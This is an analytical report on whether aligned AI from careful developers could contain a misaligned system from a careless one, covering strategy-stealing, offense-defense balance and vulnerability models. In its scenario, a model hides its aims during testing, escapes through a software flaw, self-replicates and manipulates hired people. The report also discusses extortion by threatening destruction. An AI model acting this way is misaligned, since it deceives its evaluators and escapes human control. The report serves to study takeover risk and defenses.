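# Whether aligned AI from careful developers can contain a misaligned system from a careless one

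## The containment question and the terms it uses

Several companies, and perhaps several governments, are developing advanced artificial intelligence, and some take more care than others. The least careful developer could therefore produce a dangerous system even if all the others did their work well. The containment question is whether the careful developers could then still prevent a catastrophe, with the help of AI systems that do what people want. A reliable method for building safe AI would not settle this question, because another developer could ignore the method and its system could harm people other than its own customers.

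### Systems and developers

An *aligned* system is an AI system that tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want, even when nobody is watching. A *misaligned* system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it may hide them. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a developer penalized bad behavior in training until it stopped, a system that had learned to behave well only under observation would look just like one with good aims.

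In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky set a higher bar for alignment, under which a system would pursue the objectives people would want it to if they fully understood its actions and reasoning. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, says it is very unclear how a developer could train for this or even check for it. He thinks some more modest properties might be easier to get, such as answering fairly straightforward questions honestly and letting humans alter the system or shut it down. A system with those properties could probably do a good deal of defensive work without sharing all human values.

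Some misaligned systems pose little threat. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky gives the example of a system that cares more about fun and less about health than its developer wanted. Such a system is defective, but it need not try to gain control of anything. The containment question concerns systems whose unintended aims lead them to seek power or cause mass harm, and which are capable enough to make progress toward doing so. The most capable of these are *takeover-level* systems, which could take control from humanity if nobody opposed them. The dispute is about what happens when somebody does oppose them.

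A *careful* developer takes costly steps to avoid releasing a dangerous misaligned system, and a *careless* developer does not. Care is a matter of degree, and in the interview Karnofsky imagines the three most successful companies taking one level of precaution, a less responsible group behind them taking fewer precautions, and some wholly irresponsible developers taking none. A developer may be careless without malice, because it doesn't believe in the risk or thinks the potential gain justifies it.

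### The minefield

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) calls the situation of a developer on the verge of very powerful AI "the deployment problem". If the developer builds and uses such systems as fast as it can, it may cause a global catastrophe. If it holds back, somebody less cautious may build them first and cause one. And if its systems are both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else. He compares this to a race through a minefield, in which each player hopes to stay ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers.

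The picture rests on three assumptions: that AI able to automate nearly everything humans do to advance science and technology will arrive this century, that there is a significant risk such systems will have dangerous aims of their own, and that it is hard to find out whether a particular system has such aims. Without the last assumption, the problem would be far easier, because a developer could show a careless rival the danger before the rival triggered it.

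Karnofsky's "basic hope" is that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to *contain* the incautious ones. By this he means that they can stop the incautious actors from deploying misaligned systems, stop those systems from causing a catastrophe, or both. The definition covers both a government that closes a reckless project before launch and a group of companies that shuts down a system already at large. In this report, *preventive containment* acts on a project before its system is deployed or escapes, and *reactive containment* acts on a system that already operates outside its developer's control.

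He lists six things that cautious actors can do. They can do technical work on alignment, though he warns that making a system robustly safe may take much more effort, and a different sort of effort, than making it safe enough to sell. They can assess threats by measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating the danger to others, if necessary by training a system to show a dangerous pattern while it is still too weak to do much damage. A convincing demonstration might turn a careless developer into a careful one. Cautious actors can also try to avoid races, using measures that range from sharing safety research to merging, within the limits of antitrust law. They can share information selectively, spreading safety techniques widely but limiting demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI systems might be to some parties. They should not share anything that would let a hacker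 run a dangerous system, including a model's weights (the trained parameters, which are nearly all that anyone needs to run a copy). Keeping the weights secret may require security strong enough to resist a state's hackers, which is more than a commercial firm would normally aim for. Cautious actors can also support global monitoring, in which governments look for dangerous projects and stop them, by drastic measures if the danger is imminent.

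The advice on races is hard to reconcile with what Karnofsky has said since. His 2022 illustration describes two companies that would both love to slow down but fear each other. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this picture explains "almost nothing" about the AI risk problem, because too many developers don't want to slow down and would welcome a careful competitor's withdrawal as a better chance to win. If he is right, agreements among careful developers will not remove the careless one, and more depends on containment. This conclusion also suits his employer, in which he has a large financial stake through his wife, a co-founder and its president. That conflict of interest is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute the argument.

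The remaining item on his list is *defensive deployment*, which means putting aligned systems to work quickly to reduce the harm that other systems could do. A developer should hold a system back while there is a real chance that it would cause a catastrophe, then deploy it quickly once it has good grounds for confidence that the system is safe. Capable aligned systems could help with the other items on the list by doing safety research, producing evidence about risks, and watching for dangerous projects. Their presence would also help. If aligned systems have already found and repaired most security holes, a misaligned system of similar ability has fewer to use, and if they are competing for the same customers, it will find it harder to make money or gain allies.

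In principle, a developer should deploy its system when waiting is riskier than deploying. That depends on how safe its own system is and on how close and how dangerous other developers' systems are, and the developer has poor information about all of these. Karnofsky notes that each developer could easily conclude that its own systems are the safer ones and that it should therefore go first. A careless developer could use the same reasoning to justify deploying.

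### Two neighboring problems

People also use "containment" for confining a model inside its developer's computers by restricting network access, monitoring the model, and fixing any weakness through which it might escape. Every developer of powerful AI has reason to do this, and Karnofsky recommends it. But it depends on the developer's diligence, which a careless developer lacks, and outsiders cannot do it for that developer. In this report, "containment" refers to what begins after such confinement has failed or where nobody has tried it.

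The other related project is getting the careless developer to build an aligned system after all. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the part of Anthropic's work that most excites him is making safety measures cheap and practical, then "exporting" them to other companies. If this worked everywhere, there would be no misaligned system to contain, but it is unlikely to. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that even if safe systems took only about 10 percent more effort to build than dangerous ones, the situation would still be nerve-wracking, because so many players might try to build a system without putting in the extra effort.

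### A loose system

Suppose a company some months behind the leaders trains a model to do long stretches of programming and office work without supervision. The company tests it for a few weeks, sees nothing wrong, and gives it access to the internet. But the model has an aim that nobody intended, and it behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. Once in use, it finds a flaw in the software around it and uses it to copy itself to machines the company does not control, where it begins to earn money under false names. It hires people who think they are doing ordinary freelance work. After a while, a great many copies are running in several countries and working toward the same end.

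This follows Karnofsky's general account, in which a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might need only free access to the internet. It would exploit security holes, multiply until its effective population rivaled the human one, and recruit or manipulate people. Eventually, a large coalition of AI systems and humans would be seeking control of the planet.

Others had several chances to stop it. An outside evaluator could have found the hidden aim, or a regulator could have delayed the launch. Aligned systems could have repaired the software flaw a year earlier. This is an example of *hardening*, which means removing weaknesses in software, health systems or infrastructure before anyone attacks them. After the escape, a cloud provider or a bank would have had to notice unusual activity, and somebody would have needed the authority to switch off machines in more than one country. The company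 could also have made the model harder to stop by releasing it as an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The model would then not have needed to escape, and nobody could have recalled the copies.

### Risk as a product

The risk from careless developers has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous release) × P(containment fails, given a dangerous release)

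A "dangerous release" here includes an escape as well as a deliberate launch. Preventive containment lowers the release factor, which is the chance of a dangerous release. Reactive containment lowers the containment factor, which is the chance that the defenders then fail. If these chances are 50 percent and 20 percent, the risk is 10 percent, and halving either one reduces the risk to 5 percent. The containment question is mainly about the containment factor. It covers the release factor only where aligned AI can help lower it, for example by detecting a reckless project. Ordinary safety research and regulation also lower the release factor, but they would do so even if nobody had an aligned system to defend with.

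More than one dangerous system may be released. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of failing against each one, and ten get loose over the years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. This assumes the outcomes are independent, and they may well not be. Independence also matters for layers of defense. Three layers that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in a thousand cases if they are independent, but as often as once in ten if a single weakness defeats all three. A *correlated failure* is one in which several defenses fail together because they share a cause.

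The formula also leaves out the risk from the careful developers' own systems. Karnofsky calls the danger that a developer's own powerful AI turns out to be misaligned "action risk", and the danger from other people's AI while the developer holds back "inaction risk". Defensive deployment reduces inaction risk but adds action risk. If a hurried defensive launch cuts the risk from careless developers from 10 percent to 5 percent but carries a 6 percent risk of its own, the total risk rises.

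### The six premises

Karnofsky does not set his argument out in numbered steps, but the hope of containment needs something like the following.

1. *The defenders command enough resources.* Karnofsky calls it crucial that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, be at least as powerful in aggregate as the less safe systems that others might deploy. Equal resources are enough only if they buy equal influence, as the strategy-stealing assumption has it: for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI has an equivalent one.

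2. *Defense can be won in every domain that matters.* The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to defeat an attacker's given spending. It may differ between computer security and disease, and the attacker can choose the domain where it is worst for the defender.

3. *The defenders reach the needed capability early enough.* Their *lead* is the time between careful developers reaching a capability and a careless one reaching it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, worried that the most reckless company might have the best model, precisely because it spends least on safety. In that case the lead is negative.

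4. *The defenders' own systems are aligned.* If they are not, defensive deployment adds to the number of dangerous systems.

5. *The defenders notice in time.* For preventive containment they must notice the project, and for reactive containment the system.

6. *The defenders are able and permitted to act.* A company that detects the loose system on another firm's servers may have no right to touch it.

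The premises are not independent, and a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities. Six premises at 90 percent each would yield only 53 percent that way. Thorough hardening gives defenders more time if detection is late, and a very large advantage in resources may make up for a short lead. A shortfall in the fourth premise is harder to make up for, because more resources behind a misaligned defender make matters worse. Karnofsky's guess, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is that the odds of a good outcome are better than even if most of the resources are behind reasonably well-behaved systems.

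In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that aligned AI could contain a misaligned system. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Because this claim covers careful groups as well as careless ones, it leaves no aligned AI to rely on for defense. On their view, the only protection is for nobody to build a superintelligence with those methods.

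## Whether a majority of aligned resources is enough

Defenders need enough resources to contain a misaligned system, but having a majority helps only if they use their resources as effectively as the system uses its own. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the best-known argument that they would. Christiano is an alignment researcher who formerly ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

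### The argument from symmetry

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If each group is also as good at gaining influence as the misaligned AI, all hundred parties are in the same position, so each should expect 1 percent of the influence over the future, and the humans together should expect 99 percent.

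The doubtful part is the "if", which is the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that the other player could have used. For instance, an aligned AI could run the same business as a misaligned one, with the profits going into a different bank account. In Christiano's version, each group must be able to gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which is influence whose holders can decide later what to do with it. Money is flexible in this sense, unlike a factory that can only make paperclips. He adds this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

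The appeal to symmetry rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, n players each choose an action and then receive shares of a prize. The game is *unit-sum* if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1, with every sᵢ ≥ 0

The players then can't change the size of the prize, so one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. The game is *symmetric* if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know.

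Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, provided it knows the other side's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions). If one of a hundred players is the misaligned AI, k is 100. Each of the other 99 independently picks an action with the same probabilities as the AI. By symmetry, all hundred then expect the same share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Since the shares add up to 1, the AI expects 1/100 and the others together expect 99/100. If the opposing side has several members, the majority forms teams of that size, and each team copies the whole opposing side. The teams don't need a secret way to coordinate with one another, which helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

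A narrow majority, with less than two-thirds of the players, can be sure of only half the prize, and a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the rarer color divide the prize. Two of them agree to choose different colors. If the other three all choose the same color, they get nothing, because one member of the pair is the only player with the rarer color. The best they can do is have two choose one color and the third choose the other. One of the three then shares the prize with one of the pair, so three-fifths of the players get half of it.

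Taylor also saw a difficulty in applying the theorem to the real world. Her players all choose from the same list of actions, but in reality the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A player copying another agent would therefore have to copy how that agent chooses a plan based on its circumstances, and she did not think it obvious how to do that.

Christiano treats his assumption as a plausible default and doesn't claim to have a clean argument for it. He lists eleven ways it could fail and concludes that it isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the post, however, 18 of the 23 respondents put the chance that it is a good enough approximation below 50 percent. They were a small, self-selected group, but the result shows that some people who know the argument well doubt its conclusion.

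### When the prize can shrink

The last step of Taylor's proof subtracts the AI's share from 1, which fails if anyone can destroy part of the prize. Suppose the AI ruins the world for everyone, including itself. All hundred parties get nothing, so the outcome is symmetric and the AI does no better than any human group, but the humans' 99 percent share is worthless. Copying the AI's strategy would not have helped them, since a second catastrophe doesn't cancel the first. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden traced several of the eleven failures to the fact that Taylor's argument needs a contest over a fixed total, which the real world is not.

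Even with a fixed prize, the theorem concerns expected shares. If humans' expected share is 99 percent, the AI might be certain to get 1 percent of the universe, or it might have a 1 percent chance of getting everything. Christiano said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021 that he often thinks about existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and by that measure the two cases are equally bad. For containment they are very different, because only the second includes a possible catastrophe. If misaligned systems held 10 percent of resources, the theorem would allow a 10 percent chance of humans losing everything.

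A misaligned AI could also gain by threatening destruction without carrying it out. Christiano calls this problem value-sensitive bargaining. In his example, 99 percent of agents have one set of values and 1 percent have another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy 99 units of its own resources for every one the minority lost.

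Suppose the humans think the AI will carry out its threat with probability p if they refuse. Refusing leaves them with 99 × (1 − p) percent in expectation and giving in leaves them with 50, so they do better to refuse unless p is above about one half. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If the AI asks for only 5 percent, the humans do better to give in once p exceeds about 4 percent. But this calculation covers only one threat, and a majority that is known to give in gives others a reason to acquire the same power. Christiano has no strong view about how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being "a big deal".

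Some agents may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive but risky strategies that cautious agents must avoid. Christiano doesn't worry much about this recklessness, because he thinks people trying to cause extinction are far more likely to bring it about than people who merely take risks. He accepts that fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but doesn't think they are few enough to make recklessness the larger danger, though he says he could easily be wrong. This is limited reassurance, since it makes accidents look minor only by comparing them with something worse. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that the post's list left out deliberate destruction. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might deserve a separate entry.

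### Where the two sides differ

Other failures break the symmetry itself. The first, which Christiano considers the most important on his list, is that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. In that case, "build a really smart AI" is a good strategy only for someone who happens to want what the AI wants. The alignment of the defenders' own systems is a separate premise of the containment argument, but if it fails, resources that seemed to belong to the 99 percent would also belong to the other side.

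In the interview with Filan, Christiano imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If those systems were misaligned, humans would be the minority and could not easily take back the work the systems were doing. He guessed that alignment failures make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which includes the chance that no such failure happens. If people were certain to fail at alignment as badly as possible, he would put the loss close to 100 percent.

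Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's post for a newsletter, therefore wondered how the 99-to-1 split would come about. In the scenarios that usually worry him, people fail to solve alignment, deploy misaligned systems anyway, and lose most of the resources to them. He thought the split could arise if people had mostly solved alignment and someone then created a misaligned system by accident or out of malice. Containment has its best chance in that case, where many developers are careful and one is careless.

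Human fragility is another asymmetry. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, while an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten them with an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry may also run the other way, because machines need a lot of complex infrastructure. He thinks an aligned AI could, as a last resort, put some humans into storage and revive them later, though he is almost certain this won't be necessary. He doesn't estimate how serious fragility is overall. But a defense that preserves human influence by putting people in cold storage would hardly count as preventing a catastrophe.

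An attacker can also try to change what people want. If an aligned AI takes its aims from a particular person, someone who manipulates that person can redirect the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but they may be unwilling to do so. Christiano is more concerned that some values may be easier to argue for than others, so that people who hold them can use persuasion as a strategy that people with subtler values can't copy. He ranks this above fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He has mixed feelings about how bad it would be, since he approves of some of the ways arguments change minds.

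Misaligned AIs could also coordinate better than humans if their goals are explicit and easy to write down and combine. Several of them could then pool their resources efficiently while the 99 human groups argue. Christiano expects this to be a limited problem because the minority can gain no more than the efficiencies of acting as one group, and because he thinks people who all want flexible influence already have tolerable ways to govern joint ventures. Dai was less sure that coordination gets easier in the long run.

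Finally, people care about other things besides the long-run future. If an AI with 1 percent of resources spends everything on influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that a majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. He mostly expects the effect to be small because people's short-term wishes are usually compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he isn't confident about this. For containment, this means that humans' share of resources will overstate their defense, because they use most of those resources for other things.

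### Strategies the user does not understand

Dai mainly doubts that an aligned AI could match a misaligned one. Many researchers hope to make AI safe by building systems that defer to their users and accept correction. Such a system acts on its user's present preferences, but users overlook resources that will matter later and may be unable to follow a complicated plan, let alone approve it. A misaligned AI plans directly for its own goal without these limits. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is taking up better positions, but can do nothing about it except let an AI that plays directly to win choose every move.

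Christiano replied that the aligned AI would find its moves with whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used, so it wouldn't need to observe or copy them. By short-term preferences he meant something like making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of it, or acquiring influence that the user can apply later, rather than detailed instructions such as starting a car company. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for plans that are useful for many different long-term goals. A user who expected rivals' resources to prove more valuable would want the AI to gather the same kind.

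Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that such an AI is safe, and on broad ones to argue that it is competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training, and that by "preferences" he meant what users would want after reflection. That definition raised a new problem, because an AI might conclude that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, even while the user was trying to switch it off. Christiano allowed that developers might want to make an AI accept correction in every case, even when that isn't what people would want on reflection.

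His reply seems right if users are willing to delegate the planning, but delegating makes the plans hard to judge. A chess player who lets a program choose every move will play as well as the program, but won't be able to tell a deep move from a bad one until much later. Containment is easier than general influence-seeking in one respect, because people can clearly state the goal of finding every copy of the loose system and shutting it down. They would still have to approve measures they couldn't assess, perhaps against computers they depend on. If they insist on understanding each measure first, their AI can act only as fast as they can follow.

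### Values that are costly to defend

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the assumption. He set aside the technical difficulty of aligning AI and asked whether good values might still be at a disadvantage. He distinguished this from the more familiar problem of competition that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they share an interest in reaching an agreement. Agreements don't help when one side is more competitive because of what it wants.

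Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" value system, which values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep the material there for paperclips, so it and its human rivals could agree not to waste that material. A locust would burn the galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it would have no reason to accept a deal because it wants to burn things. Whether this would give it a real advantage depends on the physics of space travel and space warfare, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert in either.

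Some of his other examples are more relevant to a careless AI company than the one about galaxies. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. They may reject an effective method because it causes suffering, or lose time by stopping to reflect. They also have to protect frail biological humans. An escaped system that hires people under false pretenses and breaks into computers has none of these burdens, whatever its ultimate goals.

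Carlsmith concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick whichever opponent gives good values the most trouble. A particular misaligned system might have scruples or vulnerabilities of its own, which could make it easier to contain if it were the only one released. But if careless developers release many, the defenders have to deal with even the most ruthless of them.

Carlsmith says the classic answer is to restrict competition, either by forbidding people to create such agents or by keeping the agents too small to matter. He finds this frightening because it requires a degree of top-down control that could turn into tyranny or stagnation. Still, he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control, at least against locust-like values.

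### Stopping a minority

Christiano makes a similar point at the end of his post. He writes that in practice a large coalition of humans doesn't have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Police, for example, can stop a burglary without copying it. This seems to me the better argument for containment because it doesn't require the two sides to be alike, but it depends on conditions that Taylor's theorem doesn't require.

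Whether a majority of resources is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, the ratio of the resources needed to stop an attack to those needed to mount it. Defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources can stop an attack if this ratio is ten, but not if it is a thousand. The ratio can't be determined from each side's share of resources. The defense may also have to reach everywhere. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the speculative possibility of vacuum decay, a physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything unless others policed every place where it could start.

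Members of the majority must also be willing to act. A company that pays for containment bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Finnveden noted that smaller groups have less incentive to contribute to such public goods, although they gain just as much from what larger groups contribute. A majority of many small holders may therefore produce less defense than one would expect from its total resources.

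Defenders who are willing to act still have to stay within the law, while a misaligned AI can ignore it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this asymmetry as fundamental. Defenders may also hesitate to use their own AI against a misaligned one. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steve Byrnes (2022) gives people's lack of trust in well-behaved AI as one reason it would often fail to stop out-of-control AI.

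The bargaining problem also makes timing important. Before a misaligned system can do anything irreversible, the majority can shut it down at little risk. Once the system can cause irreversible harm, trying to shut it down may provoke it to do so, and even a majority with 99 percent of the resources has to negotiate.

A large majority helps most in a contest over divisible things such as money, customers, computing power and allies. A loose misaligned system that tried to earn money would face 99 times as many competitors able to do the same work and would probably stay small. The majority helps much less against an irreversible act that 1 percent of the world's resources is enough to carry out. If the defenders raised their share from 99 to 99.9 percent by adding resources to their own side, the attacker would still have enough for that act. The added resources would help only if the defenders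 used them for protection before the attack.

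## Whether offense or defense has the advantage

How much a large majority of aligned systems helps depends on the offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the balance is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, inverted this ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack and the balance in this example is one third.

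### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is separate from the relative strength of the two sides, so an army five times the size of its opponent can win even where attacking costs three times as much as defending. Robert Jervis, who wrote the founding article on the subject, treated the advantage of moving first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann argued for keeping the two apart. Separating them is useful for analyzing containment because a lead gives careful developers more time to prepare, while the balance determines how much protection they get for each dollar they spend in that time.

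The offense-defense balance also depends on the kind of attack and its aim. Stealing a file and shutting down a power grid are both cyberattacks, but one may cost much more to prevent than the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance.

People also use "offense-defense balance" to mean other things, such as how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several such meanings and concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is good advice for choosing security measures but less helpful for deciding whether to rely on containment at all. If defense is hopeless against some kind of attack, the only protection is to keep anyone from releasing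 a system that could carry it out.

### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio in the $3 million example need not be fixed, so an attacker would not necessarily need $6 million to overcome a $2 million defense. Suppose a country builds a wall along half its border. The wall achieves very little, because an invader can walk around it. If the country spends twice as much and closes the gap, it gets far more than twice the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line, a string of fortifications in the east, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

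In simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, when both sides invest little, extra investment helps the attacker, who can concentrate on the places the defender has neglected. When both invest a great deal, the defender begins to cover every place, and further investment helps defense. An AI tool that is better at finding software flaws has the same effect as hiring more people to look for them, so if everybody gets the tool, both sides have in effect raised their investment.

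Their cyberattack model concerns *zero days*, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a piece of software has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The attacker finds N·p flaws on average. The defender has missed a fraction 1 − p of these, so the number the attacker can use is

usable flaws = N · p · (1 − p)

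With 100 flaws, the attacker can use 9 if each side finds 10 percent of them, and 25 if each finds 50 percent. The number falls to 9 again if each finds 90 percent, and to about 1 if each finds 99 percent. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and it helps the defender after that.

The attacker and defender may not be equally good at finding flaws. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds a share a of them and the defender independently finds a share d, the attacker can use N·a·(1 − d) flaws on average. If there are 100 flaws, and the attacker finds half of them and the defender 99 percent, the attacker can use only half a flaw on average. Careful developers with more computing power and better models could hope for a similar advantage.

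One of the strong assumptions behind this result is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and if they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has nothing to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might make discoveries more alike than those of human experts working in their own ways. That would help defenders if the misaligned system resembled theirs, as it might if all the systems had learned from similar data. However, the security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that human attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so looking for flaws does defenders little good. The best study available at the time supported him, though not conclusively.

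The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period it covers. Real software keeps changing, and even a repair can introduce a flaw. Defenders therefore have to find most existing flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense would have a decisive advantage if tools became good enough to do that.

### Flaws that nobody fixes

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use N·p·(1 − p/2) flaws, which is 49.5 when p is 0.9, instead of 9.

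| Share of 100 flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half | Chance of at least one usable flaw if the defender fixes all it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 50 | about 63% |

If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, its worst point is at p = 1/(2f), where p is the share of flaws each side finds. At f = 0.9 this is about 0.56, and better tools help the defender beyond that point. At f = 0.5 the worst point is p = 1, so better tools always help the attacker and the number of usable flaws never falls. Announcing a flaw makes matters worse for anyone who hasn't installed the repair, because attackers no longer have to find it themselves. If each side finds 90 percent of the flaws, half the repairs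 are missing, and the defender's finds are announced, the attacker could use 54 flaws.

Many organizations are slow to fix security flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", in contrast to companies such as Google, which has used AI to find a flaw in the widely used SQLite database software and get it fixed before release. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year. These figures do not give a value for f, since a business may install updates quickly without a written policy or ignore the policy it has. Project Glasswing, a program for hardening widely used software, gives more direct evidence on how many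 of the flaws AI finds get fixed.

Murphy and Stone object that the scaling argument assumes defenders will invest, but a company that expects no attack may see no reason to. They think companies have often gotten away with weak defenses so far because attacks need skilled people, and there are more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. AI could remove that limit by making each additional attack cheap. They expect companies to spend more on defense, but probably only after suffering serious damage. This weakens containment even if the leading companies are well defended, because an escaped system that needs money and computers could take them from poorly defended businesses.

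There is little evidence on whether AI has so far helped attackers or defenders more. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is contributing to faster and larger cyberattacks, but that its exact effect on their frequency is unknown. A rise in recorded attacks could also reflect better detection. The attacks they reviewed mostly used AI to speed up or scale up familiar methods. Much of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do without restrictions.

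Bengio and colleagues identify one disadvantage that only defenders face. A hospital or power company needs to know that an AI security tool is reliable before putting it in charge of anything important, and there are no standard methods for establishing this. An attacker can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails. They also say that the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment. The same model could help defense if its developer gave security teams early access, or offense if the developer released it to everyone at once.

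### When one flaw is enough

An average of one usable flaw sounds close to safety, but it isn't if one flaw is all the attacker needs. The chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − p · (1 − p))^N

If an attacker and a defender each have an independent 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw in a program with 100 flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed is about 63 percent. With 1,000 flaws, that chance is over 99.9 percent, even though both sides are just as thorough. To bring it down to 1 percent for the smaller program, both would have to find 99.99 percent of the flaws.

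These figures are too pessimistic when an attack requires several flaws. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four zero days. With 100 flaws and p = 0.99, the chance that four or more are usable is about 2 percent, and even then the attacker might not be able to combine them. Defenders can make an attack require several flaws by putting several barriers between an intruder and anything valuable, as long as the barriers do not share a weakness.

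How well such layers work depends on speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how quickly defenders detect an intruder with how quickly the intruder gets past each defense. Defenders who lose some of their speed advantage can make up for it by adding layers in proportion, but even a small loss is as bad for them as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. A misaligned system that works much faster than human security staff could therefore be more dangerous than a great many human attackers.

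Defenders can, however, slow an attack by locking accounts, limiting how fast data leaves a network, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often choose to move slowly too, because moving quickly might set off an alarm.

### Preventing an attack and detecting one

These delays work only if they come before the damage. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) distinguish prevention, which makes a harmful action impossible, from detection, which means noticing the action and responding. They prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

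The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it is hardly surprising that detection fails. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that becomes final the moment an AI agent sends it. It is false if the bank holds large payments until somebody confirms them by telephone, though Nagaraj and Lee would count such a rule as prevention. A check therefore has to come before the action becomes irreversible. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning might stop a slow theft, but not an attack that is over in a minute.

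Nagaraj and Lee also model an attacker who responds to defense by dividing a fixed amount of effort between a channel that defenders can monitor and one that they can't. With no spending on detection, the attacker puts 14 percent of its effort into the unmonitored channel. At the highest level of spending in the model, that share reaches 99.8 percent, and the harm done through the channel rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units. Detection increases irreversible harm in this model because the unmonitored channel is also the one that causes it. Some real irreversible attacks might be easy to detect in advance. The numbers are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee stress, and nobody has estimated them from real attacks.

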